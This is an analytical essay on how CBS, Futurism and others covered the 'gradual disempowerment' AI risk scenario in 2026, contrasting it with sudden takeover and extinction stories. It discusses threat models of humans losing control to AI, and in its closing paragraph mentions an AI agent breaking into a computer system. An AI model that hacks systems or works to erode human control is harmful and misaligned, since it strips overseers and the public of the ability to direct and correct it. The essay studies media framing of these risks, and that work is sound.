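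Raviv quoted Jay Chooi, the founder of Robocurve, a company that evaluates the role of robots in workplaces. Chooi worried most about gradual disempowerment. He said that many people felt powerless because solving it would take "a whole-of-society approach". No single laboratory can fix the problem, which is a reason to think it might be the hardest to stop. The headline's "may" is important, however, because Tom Davidson had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that the problem would develop slowly enough for people to notice and respond.

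CBS disclosed that Raviv was a fellow funded through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that supports news coverage of AI. The funding may help explain why a large broadcaster had a reporter available for such an abstract subject. It doesn't show that the center chose the topic or influenced what he wrote.

By the next evening, CBS had replaced the video at the top of the page, which was about extinction and the need for oversight, with one about this "often neglected" scenario. The magazine Futurism had also published *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI* (Landymore, 2026). Landymore explained how the scenario differs from a sudden takeover by quoting Kulveit and colleagues (2025), who wrote that disempowerment needs no "deliberate scheme or powergrab by AI systems". People and organisations adopt AI because it seems useful, and lose influence as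 a result.

Landymore's examples from the present were about individuals: students who let ChatGPT do their homework, people mocked as "meat proxies" because they ask AI to plan everything, and a hiking trip planned by AI that left people stranded on a dangerous mountain. He presented mass replacement of workers as a "more extreme imagining" of the scenario, but in the 2025 paper it is one of the main ways that people lose influence. Workers can't regain bargaining power just by thinking more carefully, the way a hiker can learn from one bad trip to check the route next time.

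Landymore also credited the paper with coining the term "gradual disempowerment", though Eisenpress had used nearly the same words as a title a year before the paper appeared. The general worry had reached ordinary readers even earlier. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, an essay published when ChatGPT was new, argued that AI was unlikely to enslave humanity but could take over many aspects of people's lives. CBS was probably right that most of its readers didn't know the 2025 argument, though some may have seen a version of it.

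### Why 2026?

The reasons for the wave of extinction stories are fairly well documented. Franzen listed the resignation and the warnings. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also pointed to a year of rapid progress in AI's autonomy, hacking ability and usefulness for AI research, and reported a warning from Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board. Ortutay and Chan added that several executives had endorsed slowing development.

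There is less evidence about why CBS covered the gradual scenario. The headline, "the AI doom scenario you've never heard of", suggests that an unfamiliar scenario was appealing because readers had already heard a good deal about the others. New assistants gave Raviv a topical opening, and worry about jobs probably made the argument easier to follow. These explanations are guesses, but Futurism's reason is much clearer, since Landymore was reporting on the CBS article. Two connected articles in two days are little evidence of a lasting rise in attention.

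Security incidents could have either helped or hindered press coverage of structural risk. They made it easier to believe that people might lose control of AI, but an agent that breaks into a computer system is an example of sudden, active loss of control. Coxon complained that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" even for extinction. A process with no villain and perhaps no decisive day is even harder for a reporter to convey, as Bostrom's remarks on good-story bias would suggest.
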